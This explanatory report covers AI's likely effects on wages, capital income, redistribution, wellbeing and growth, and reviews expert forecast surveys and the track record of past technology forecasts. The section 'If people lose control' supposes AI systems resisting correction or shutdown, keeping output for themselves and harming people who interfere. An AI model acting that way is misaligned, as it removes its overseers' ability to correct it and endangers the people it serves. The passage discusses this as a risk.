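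*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo's chapter, treats the benefit to workers as much less certain. Restrepo starts from an economy without any automation. Today's workers already earn more than they would in that economy because they use computers, so their pay could fall from its present level without contradicting his result. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages collapse if human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Wages may fall before then if automation outpaces investment. If some human tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may instead rise forever.

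The effect on workers also depends on how quickly automation spreads. If a shortage of computing slows it, pay adjusts gradually and people have time to change occupations. If computing is plentiful and each new AI ability spreads at once, pay suddenly drops by a large amount in some occupations and temporarily rises well above normal in others.

### Cheap AI and scarce everything else

Past inventions are the optimists' best evidence. By William Nordhaus's estimate, American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value they created, because competitors copied them and prices fell. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) points out that AI costs a lot to develop but little to copy. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Both facts limit what the leading companies can charge. An economist quoted in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*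 (McGeever, 2026) thinks AI could cut prices in health care and business services, which would raise living standards even if pay did not rise much.

However, high development costs also favour large firms, and chips and power stations can't be downloaded like software. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do all essential work, the supply of computers and robots will limit production, and their owners' share of income will approach 100 percent. Free software would not prevent this, because it would make the hardware more useful.

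Capital is spread less evenly than the ability to earn a wage, which is fairly equal because everyone is born with one brain. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and automation adds little to the value of an ordinary house. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 19 percent of American corporate capital in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2000.

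Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share of income will probably rise but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. For that to happen, each additional machine would have to keep earning more than investors require, however many already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because new chips quickly reduce the value of old ones, and investors have to earn that loss back. Albrecht thinks capital's share could level off at 60 or 70 percent. Even then, people who live on wages alone would receive a much smaller part of total income than today.

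Lower prices help less if people use the savings to bid up the price of things that AI cannot make more plentiful. Suppose a family spends 20 percent of its budget on things that AI makes half as expensive, and 30 percent on rent. The family saves 10 percent of its budget, but loses all of that saving if rents rise by a third because people with more money to spend are competing for the same homes. Building more homes would prevent this, but local planning rules often block it.

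### Will governments share the gains?

Workers' share of income was falling long before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share in American business outside farming fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The 60 percent used in the scenarios is a conventional figure for the whole economy. McGeever blames the fall on technology, globalisation and weaker bargaining power.

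Automation could weaken workers' position much further. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a fully automated economy, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed." Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, in which case people might not even receive the wages the models predict.

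Pensioners are a good counterexample. They can't strike, and most produce nothing for sale, yet democracies pay them large pensions because they vote. France spends about 30 percent of its GDP on social programmes of all kinds. But the workers who built these systems had power because governments and employers needed them. We can't use a growth model to determine whether people could build or defend such systems after losing that power, because that depends on politics.

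The sums involved in sharing the gains are manageable. In the extreme scenario, the owners' income after replacing worn-out equipment doubles, from about 22.5 to 45 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. With GDP of $75,000 per person, the extra income is about $17,000 per person. A one-third tax on that extra income could pay every resident about $5,600 a year, provided investors did not respond by building less.

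The main dispute about capital taxes is over that proviso. Trammell thinks that once machines can replace all labour, a steep worldwide tax on capital, or on the income from it, is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. Albrecht argues that until then the tax would hurt workers, because it would lead to fewer machines and therefore lower wages. The wage figures above support him for the period to 2030. In the extreme scenario, average pay is 30 percent higher when capital is plentiful and 9 percent lower when it is scarce. Taxes on land avoid this problem because they don't reduce the amount of land.

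Governments could also give people shares instead of cash. Growiec and colleagues favour "universal basic capital", in which everyone owns part of the machines, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would lose its funding just as people came to need it. As a small precedent, Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

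Poor countries are in a much weaker position. For decades their best route to growth has been to combine cheap labour with imported machines and know-how. Trammell expects this kind of growth to slow or stop when machines can replace labour, since factory owners would no longer need to seek out low-wage workers. If foreigners own the AI, most of the profits will also be made abroad, where a poor country's government cannot tax them. The government could tax purchases of AI services, but that would make them more expensive for its own people.

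Optimists argue that poor countries can benefit from AI without owning it, as farmers in Asia benefited from new seeds that others had bred. A reliable AI doctor would be worth most where human doctors are scarce. AI could bring these countries large gains in health and education, but their people would still need an income to pay for food and housing. If a country's workers can no longer sell their labour abroad, the country will depend on natural resources or on transfers from richer countries, which have rarely given even 1 percent of their income in aid.

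### Does more income mean better lives?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier since the 1940s, though their incomes had grown a great deal. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours', so a rise for everyone does little to make people happier.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and they saw no income level beyond which more money stopped mattering. Satisfaction also usually rose as a country's economy grew, though the United States was an exception. Japan's survey question had changed over the years, which weakened a favourite example of growth without happiness. Easterlin replied that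 happiness and income move together over a few years of boom or recession, but not over decades.

Studies of individuals favour the critics. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) followed Swedish lottery players and found that large prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, though the effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. But lottery winners get richer while their neighbours don't, so the study can't show what happens when everyone's income rises.

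Life satisfaction seems to depend on the percentage by which income rises. Across countries, a doubling of income is associated with roughly half a point more satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, whether income starts at $2,000 or $75,000. An extra $1,000 a year would therefore raise satisfaction about 30 times as much for someone on $2,000 as for someone on $75,000. If this pattern holds over time, AI's effect on wellbeing depends much more on who receives the extra income than on whether GDP grows by 20 or 30 percent.

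Jobs also give people more than income. O'Neill and colleagues recall John Maynard Keynes's warning in 1930 that ending scarcity would deprive people of their traditional purpose. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested the value of work among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh by giving some people paid work and others a similar amount of cash without work. Paid work substantially improved mental wellbeing, while cash alone had little effect. Many of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay.

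Refugees in a camp have few other ways to spend their time, so the result may not apply to people with money, friends and freedom to travel. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from the shame of not doing what others expect. If hardly anyone had a job, that shame might fade, but people would still need something to do that mattered to somebody else.

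### If people lose control

All these arguments depend on people remaining in charge. AI systems could come to pursue aims that nobody intended, and become able to stop people from correcting them or switching them off. They might still build factories and data centres very quickly, so output could soar while people got none of it. Growiec and colleagues note that a country's residents lose the income that autonomous AI keeps for itself, just as they lose income that goes to foreign owners. Such systems could also take the land and energy that people need to live, or kill people to prevent interference.

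People could also deliberately use AI to cause great harm. A small group might use it to seize power, or to design a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks like these out of their model, so the 32 percent rise in GDP in their extreme scenario doesn't account for them.

In a survey cited by O'Neill and colleagues, about two-thirds of computer scientists thought advanced AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but 38 percent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 percent or more. These figures are only judgements, but even a 10 percent chance of extinction would outweigh the benefits of a great deal of growth. In a rich country where people rate their lives at 7 out of 10, doubling everyone's income might add half a point. If extinction counts as zero, a 10 percent chance of it lowers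 the expected rating by 0.7 points.

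## What do economists, AI experts and forecasters expect?

Most economists, AI experts and forecasters expect AI to become far more capable while the economy grows only a little faster. In the most detailed survey so far, the median economist forecast American growth of 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and 3.5 percent if AI could outdo people at most mental and physical work by 2030. The median AI expert forecast 5.3 percent in that case, and every group's median was far below 30 percent.

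### Who answered

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned five groups between October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

| Group | People | How the researchers found them | What might sway them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | Authors of work on AI or growth, conference speakers, staff of top departments | Loyalty to their own models |
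| AI company staff | 27 | Random picks at leading AI companies and well-funded start-ups | Jobs, and often shares, in AI |
| AI policy researchers | 25 | Random picks at American think tanks | Careers that depend on AI being important |
| Superforecasters | 38 | Contacts from earlier projects, all with excellent records in forecasting contests | Little direct interest |
| General public | 401 | An online survey panel | Worry about their own jobs |

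The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. People willing to spend that long answering questions about AI probably find the subject more important than those who decline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the economists as "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the researchers' own list of well-known economists. Karger and his co-authors gave more weight to respondents from under-represented regions and levels of experience, but this changed the results little.

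Experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best written explanations but none for accuracy. The money came from Open Philanthropy, where Tom Davidson and David Roodman did their work on explosive growth. If the funder's interests had shaped the answers, the forecasts would probably have been higher.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. These are a few of the examples:

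| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature, but people still make nearly all breakthroughs | Runs labs with human assistants and improves solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Beats every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
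| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so laws or habits could still keep people from using it in any of them.

Respondents then estimated the probability that a hypothetical panel of experts, voting at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best fit.

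| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39 percent | 47 percent | 14 percent |
| AI experts (company staff and policy researchers) | 38 percent | 46 percent | 16 percent |
| Superforecasters | 45 percent | 42 percent | 13 percent |
| General public | 41 percent | 41 percent | 18 percent |

The groups' answers are surprisingly close. One reason may be that everyone had first seen the results of an earlier survey in which experts expected 22 percent of such a panel to choose the rapid scenario.

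### What they forecast

Each person forecast growth twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming a particular scenario. For the rapid scenario, they also gave a low growth rate, with a 10 percent chance that actual growth would be lower, and a high one, with a 10 percent chance that it would be higher. The last column shows the range between the median low rate and the median high rate.

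| Median forecast of US growth, percent a year | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if rapid | 2045–2049 if rapid | 80 percent interval, 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

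The economists expect the American economy to grow at 2.5 percent, close to its recent rate of 2.4 percent, even though an ageing population should slow it down. The two other long-term projections that Karger and colleagues cite put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a percentage point lower than the economists' forecast. The economists expect 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, which suggests that AI accounts for roughly half of the difference.

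The economists also forecast how people would fare:

| United States | Latest figure | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6 percent | 58.3 percent | 55.0 percent |
| Unemployment | 4 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| Labour share | 55.5 percent | 50 percent | 45 percent |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent |
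| Median household income (2023 dollars) | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

In these forecasts, rapid AI progress would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect, but would raise median household income by only 7 percent and slightly lower average life satisfaction. The economists therefore accept a mild version of the claim that AI will raise output, but are much more doubtful that the gains will reach most people or improve their lives.

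They do not expect a very high unemployment rate, because people who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed. The share of adults who work or look for work is a better measure of lost jobs. If AI progresses slowly, they expect this share to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. If it progresses rapidly, they expect the share to be another 4.2 points lower, equal to about 11 million of today's American adults.

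The public is slightly more optimistic than the economists about jobs, but it wants governments to do more. Some 57 percent of the public supports a guaranteed public job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14 percent of the economists. Both groups like retraining programmes.

### Why so little growth from such capable machines?

The economists most often mentioned delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to noticeably raise productivity, and many respondents expected the same of AI. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, lower immigration, a limited supply of chips, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some thought rapid AI progress might itself reduce output, through unrest, war or a loss of control over AI.

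The people with the highest growth forecasts put most weight on scientific breakthroughs. A few argued that GDP would no longer be a very meaningful measure, for example because nobody knows whether it would include a factory in space.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weak one for the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, firms would by then have had more than fifteen years to reorganise around machines that outperform people at most work. American productivity picked up about 25 years after the first microprocessor, which could do far less than these machines. Yet the economists' growth forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent between the two periods. They must either expect other limits to hold for decades or have stayed close to the historical average out of caution. Karger and his co-authors concede that the charts of past growth shown in the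 survey may have moved answers closer to past rates.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Published growth forecasts differ far more than the survey medians do. Daron Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts the gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries where AI can affect the most work. In Anton Korinek's model of an economy where machines can do everything people do, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year.

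Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI and METR, compared forecasts like these in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Korinek would largely agree about how a given AI system would affect growth, but they expect very different systems. Cunningham compared only published forecasts, and people with striking views are more likely to publish one.

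Karger and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the spread in the economists' forecasts for growth to 2030:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
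| Economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3 percent |

The second and fourth rows both measure disagreement between people, and the second is about fifty times larger than the fourth. The same pattern appears in every group and for 2050. Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists.

This result depends on respondents expecting rapid progress to have only a modest effect on growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 30 percent, the same increase would raise expected growth by 3.7 points, so the probability of rapid progress would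 matter much more.

An invented example in the appendix illustrates the same point. Two forecasters expect growth of 8 and 6 percent under rapid progress, which they consider 40 and 10 percent likely, respectively. Differences between the scenarios account for 89 percent of the spread.

Cunningham and Karger can therefore both be right about the people they studied. Economists who expect capable AI to have modest effects have little reason to argue about when it will arrive. They disagree with people who expect explosive growth about both when capable AI will arrive and how much it will affect the economy. The "rapid" scenario also covers everything from AI just above the moderate scenario to machines far more capable than any person, so two economists who seem to disagree about economics may be picturing different AI.

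### The chance of growth above 7 percent

Forecasts like these come in two parts that are easy to combine. The economists' 80 percent interval leaves a 10 percent chance on each side, so if progress is rapid, growth in the late 2040s has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 7 percent. They give rapid progress itself a probability of 14 percent. The rapid scenario therefore contributes

0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014, or 1.4 percent

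to the chance of growth above 7 percent. Someone impressed by AI's recent progress might raise the first number to 60 percent. Someone persuaded by the models of explosive growth might raise the second to 40 percent.

| | 10 percent chance of such growth, given rapid progress | 40 percent chance of such growth, given rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 percent chance of rapid progress | 1.4 percent | 5.6 percent |
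| 60 percent chance of rapid progress | 6 percent | 24 percent |

Changing either number raises the result about fourfold, and changing both raises it seventeenfold. A person who gives 1.4 percent and a person who gives 24 percent can still find out which number they disagree about and argue about that.

The sum leaves out growth above 7 percent in the other two scenarios. Even a 2 percent chance of such growth in those scenarios would add 0.86 × 0.02, or 1.7 percentage points, and more than double the economists' total. That chance is plausible because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the growth comes 15 to 20 years later. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the AI described in the rapid scenario could still exist by 2040.

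Multiplying two typical answers also ignores the correlation between people's answers. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance and fast growth a 5 percent chance, and another gives them 23 and 15 percent. The averages are 14 and 10 percent, which multiply to 1.4 percent. Multiplying each economist's answers first gives 0.25 and 3.45 percent, which average 1.85 percent. The typical interval is also too narrow to represent the whole group. When Karger and colleagues pooled every economist's full range of forecasts for the rapid scenario, the growth rate with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded rose from 7.0 to 8.4 percent.

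Even 7 percent is far below explosive growth. It would double the economy every ten years, as China's did for decades.

### What has changed since the survey

No single one of the three scenarios describes AI in December 2026. In mathematics, AI has gone well past the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled about a third of the most-discussed open problems within six months, which looks more like the rapid scenario. In software, agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts them somewhere between the slow and moderate scenarios. Robots are much further behind, and driverless taxis still work only in selected areas. No AI has yet produced the cancer cures or energy-storage materials of the rapid scenario.

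Given these results, 14 percent looks too low for the mental half of the rapid scenario. But four years is a short time for the physical half to happen, and the 2030 expert panel would have to choose one label for both halves.

Answers shifted somewhat in later surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that helped to run the main survey, also regularly questions a standing panel of experts (economists, AI company staff, computer scientists and policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. It picked many of the experts for their publications or their work at leading AI companies. In February 2026 it gave this panel a short version of the main survey.

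| Median answers | Chance of rapid progress, main survey | Chance of rapid progress, panel | Growth in 2045–2049 if rapid, main survey | Growth in 2045–2049 if rapid, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10 percent | 20 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| AI experts | 15 percent | 23 percent | 5.3 percent | 6.0 percent |
| Superforecasters | 10 percent | 15 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.4 percent |

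The panel thought rapid progress was considerably more likely than the other survey's experts did, but expected it to produce similar growth. The two surveys recruited their experts differently, so the gap does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

Asking the same people twice gives better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panellists' answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give a 24 percent chance to level 9 and an 11 percent chance to level 10.

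That makes a 35 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as farming by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the growth forecasts. In February, the panel's median expert gave only a 10 percent chance of American growth above 6 percent in the late 2040s. A technology can change how people live without speeding up GDP growth, as electricity did. But I suspect that many people give bolder answers when they choose between words than when they estimate percentages.

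In the same round, experts forecast when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2039.

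On shorter-term questions, AI has tended to progress faster than the panel expected. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR's measurement in May was already 3.1 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel also substantially underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems.

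Between 16 June and 7 July 2026 the panel considered AI's benefits. The results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, are the most hopeful so far about health:

| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
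| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more. Poorer economies would grow by close to 6 percent, about as fast as in the 2000s, so they would gain much less from AI than rich ones. Several panellists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The panel expects the world's average life satisfaction to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 out of 10 in 2040, however fast AI advances.

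These rounds all closed before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Respondents in a new round might well give rapid progress a higher probability. Judging by the panel's answers in February, growth forecasts would probably change much less.

### What interest rates and share prices imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. They influence prices in proportion to their wealth, and people who own AI shares have a reason to promote them, but anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it.

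Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates should show whether investors expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save for thirty years from now if they expect to be very rich by then, and no reason if they expect AI to have killed everyone, so in either case they would lend only at a high rate. Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates were low, so the three economists concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon. Halperin is also a co-author of the main survey.

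The argument works well against confident predictions and badly against moderate ones. Take a bond that makes a single payment, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. If AI makes its owner so rich that the payment no longer matters, the bond turns out to be worthless to them. A probability p of that outcome lowers what they will pay for the bond by at most a fraction p, which raises its yearly return by at most

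−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

A p of 14 percent would add half a percentage point to annual interest rates, which is too little to distinguish from the other things that move them. A p of 60 percent would add 3 points. The American government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds returned about 2.5 percent a year in 2025, so investors probably did not think p was as high as 60 percent. They could easily have agreed with the economists' 14 percent.

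Investors' reactions to new AI models are harder to interpret. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term interest rates typically fell after major releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. The simplest reading is that investors came to see both a boom and a catastrophe as less likely. But there were few releases, and other news moves bond prices every day. Interest rates may also fall because investors who expect AI to take their income save more.

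High share prices for AI companies are weaker evidence that AI will transform human life than they look. The chipmaker Nvidia reached a value of $5 trillion in October 2025. For investors who want a return of 5 percent a year, steady profits of $250 billion a year would justify that value, which is less than 1 percent of American GDP. A company can earn that much in an economy growing at 2 percent a year, partly by taking business from others.

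## How well have people predicted the course of technological change?

People have often been right about the direction of technological change, especially when they extended a steady trend. They have been worse at predicting when changes would happen, and worse still at predicting how people would live with the results. Reviews of old long-range forecasts usually find that between a third and a half came true, but the figure depends heavily on who judges them.

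### Keynes got incomes right and working hours wrong

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. The Great Depression had just begun, and he thought the pessimism around him was wildly mistaken. He also imagined people sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares both predictions with British records.

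| Britain | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's prediction for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400 to 800 |
| Men's paid working hours per year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |

Income reached Keynes's range almost twenty years early. A four- to eightfold rise over a century requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year, so he was assuming that growth would continue at roughly the rate of his own time. He made his wider claim, that humanity would solve its economic problem, conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has since quadrupled, yet British income still grew as he expected. A trend like that can continue through major disruptions because thousands of separate inventions and investments contribute to it.

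The forecast of working hours depended on what people would want once they were richer. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be better off than their neighbours. He accepted that the second might be insatiable, but expected most people to lose interest in earning more once they had satisfied the first. Others made the same mistake, including the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*

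Economists have several explanations. Higher wages mean that people give up more income when they take an afternoon off, new products give them new reasons to earn, and many people try to keep up with their neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* blames inequality instead, arguing that working hours stopped falling after the 1980s because the well-off took most of the productivity gains. But British men's hours fell by another 11 percent between 1981 and 2011.

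People also took much of their extra leisure at the end of their lives. A British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. The waking hours he could expect to spend outside paid work over his life rose by 58 percent. Crafts estimates that a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw would have raised those hours by 53 percent. By this estimate, Keynes slightly underestimated how much free time people would gain. However, men spent more of that time on housework as married women took jobs, so leisure in the narrow sense rose by only about 42 percent.

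Long retirements may even have helped to keep the working week long, because people have to save for them. Keynes never forecast working hours over a whole lifetime, so the calculation does not make his prediction correct. But it shows that a forecaster can be roughly right about how much something will change and still be wrong about the form the change takes.

### What share of old forecasts came true?

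*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35 percent) had succeeded.

A forecast succeeded if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

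| | Forecasts checked | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48 percent |
| Models | 109 | 38 percent |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30 percent |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16 percent |
| **By subject** | | |
| Population | 135 | 41 percent |
| Technology | 128 | 37 percent |
| The economy | 91 | 19 percent |

Forecasts about the economy did poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about the growth forecasts for the 2040s. Experts' forecasts also did poorly, but that result is less informative because all 61 came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. Some were also hard to score. For example, the report predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wider use of ordinary ones.

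Mullins estimates that random guesses would have succeeded 21 percent of the time and concludes that every method did better, but the statistics do not support that conclusion. The test could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts' success rate was below 21 percent, though the difference was small enough that it could have been bad luck.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, doesn't find the 21 percent baseline convincing either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that we can learn surprisingly little from old forecasts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. They often had no reason to expect anyone to check their accuracy. There is also seldom a simple rival forecast to compare theirs with, so it is hard to tell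 skill from a habit of predicting easy things.

Forecasts in the 2018 study did about equally well however far ahead they looked: 34 percent succeeded at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. This is partly because the marking rule allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still pass, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which also covered shorter forecasts, found that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when.

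Computing has been easier to predict than most technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45 percent accurate. The experts gave high marks to the forecasts about the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts, and low marks to those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967 and kept falling.

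Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Getting 45 percent of such specific claims right is respectable, but a reader who trusted their stated confidence would have expected about twice as many of these inventions.

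### The same predictions, marked three ways

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examines how well thoughtful non-specialists predict the distant future. Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions were about events at least 30 years away. Writing in 1964 about 2014, Asimov correctly predicted that people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

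Karnofsky left out predictions that Arb had marked as ambiguous or near misses. The last two columns below show the results if those predictions are counted as wrong or as right.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without them | If they count as wrong | If they count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 percent | 35 percent | 56 percent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 percent | 40 percent | 54 percent |
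| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 percent | 28 percent | 39 percent |

The programmer Dan Luu objects to counting near misses as correct. He would also exclude many of the predictions that Arb marked as right, because they were only claims that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would continue.

How predictions are marked makes a much larger difference to the score of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the singularity. Admirers credit him with 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86 percent. Luu checked the list behind that claim, counted only the predictions that had come true as written, and got 7 percent.

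The two critics even disagree about how to summarize data they share. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false. Of all the votes, 12 percent were "true" and 52 percent were "false". Because volunteers skipped many predictions, Luu prefers to average the votes on each one, and by that method only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, so the share that rounds to "false" also drops, to 30 percent. Kurzweil's record for 2019 is poor by either method.

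Karnofsky concludes that people who are right about half the time on hard questions are worth listening to, and that today's AI forecasters put far more effort into their predictions than a novelist writing to a deadline would. Luu replies that effort helps only if it goes into understanding the subject. The worst forecasters in his review applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. The best, including Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders in the 1990s, knew their field in detail and studied their own mistakes. But Luu picked these successful forecasters from memory, which favours people known for having been right.

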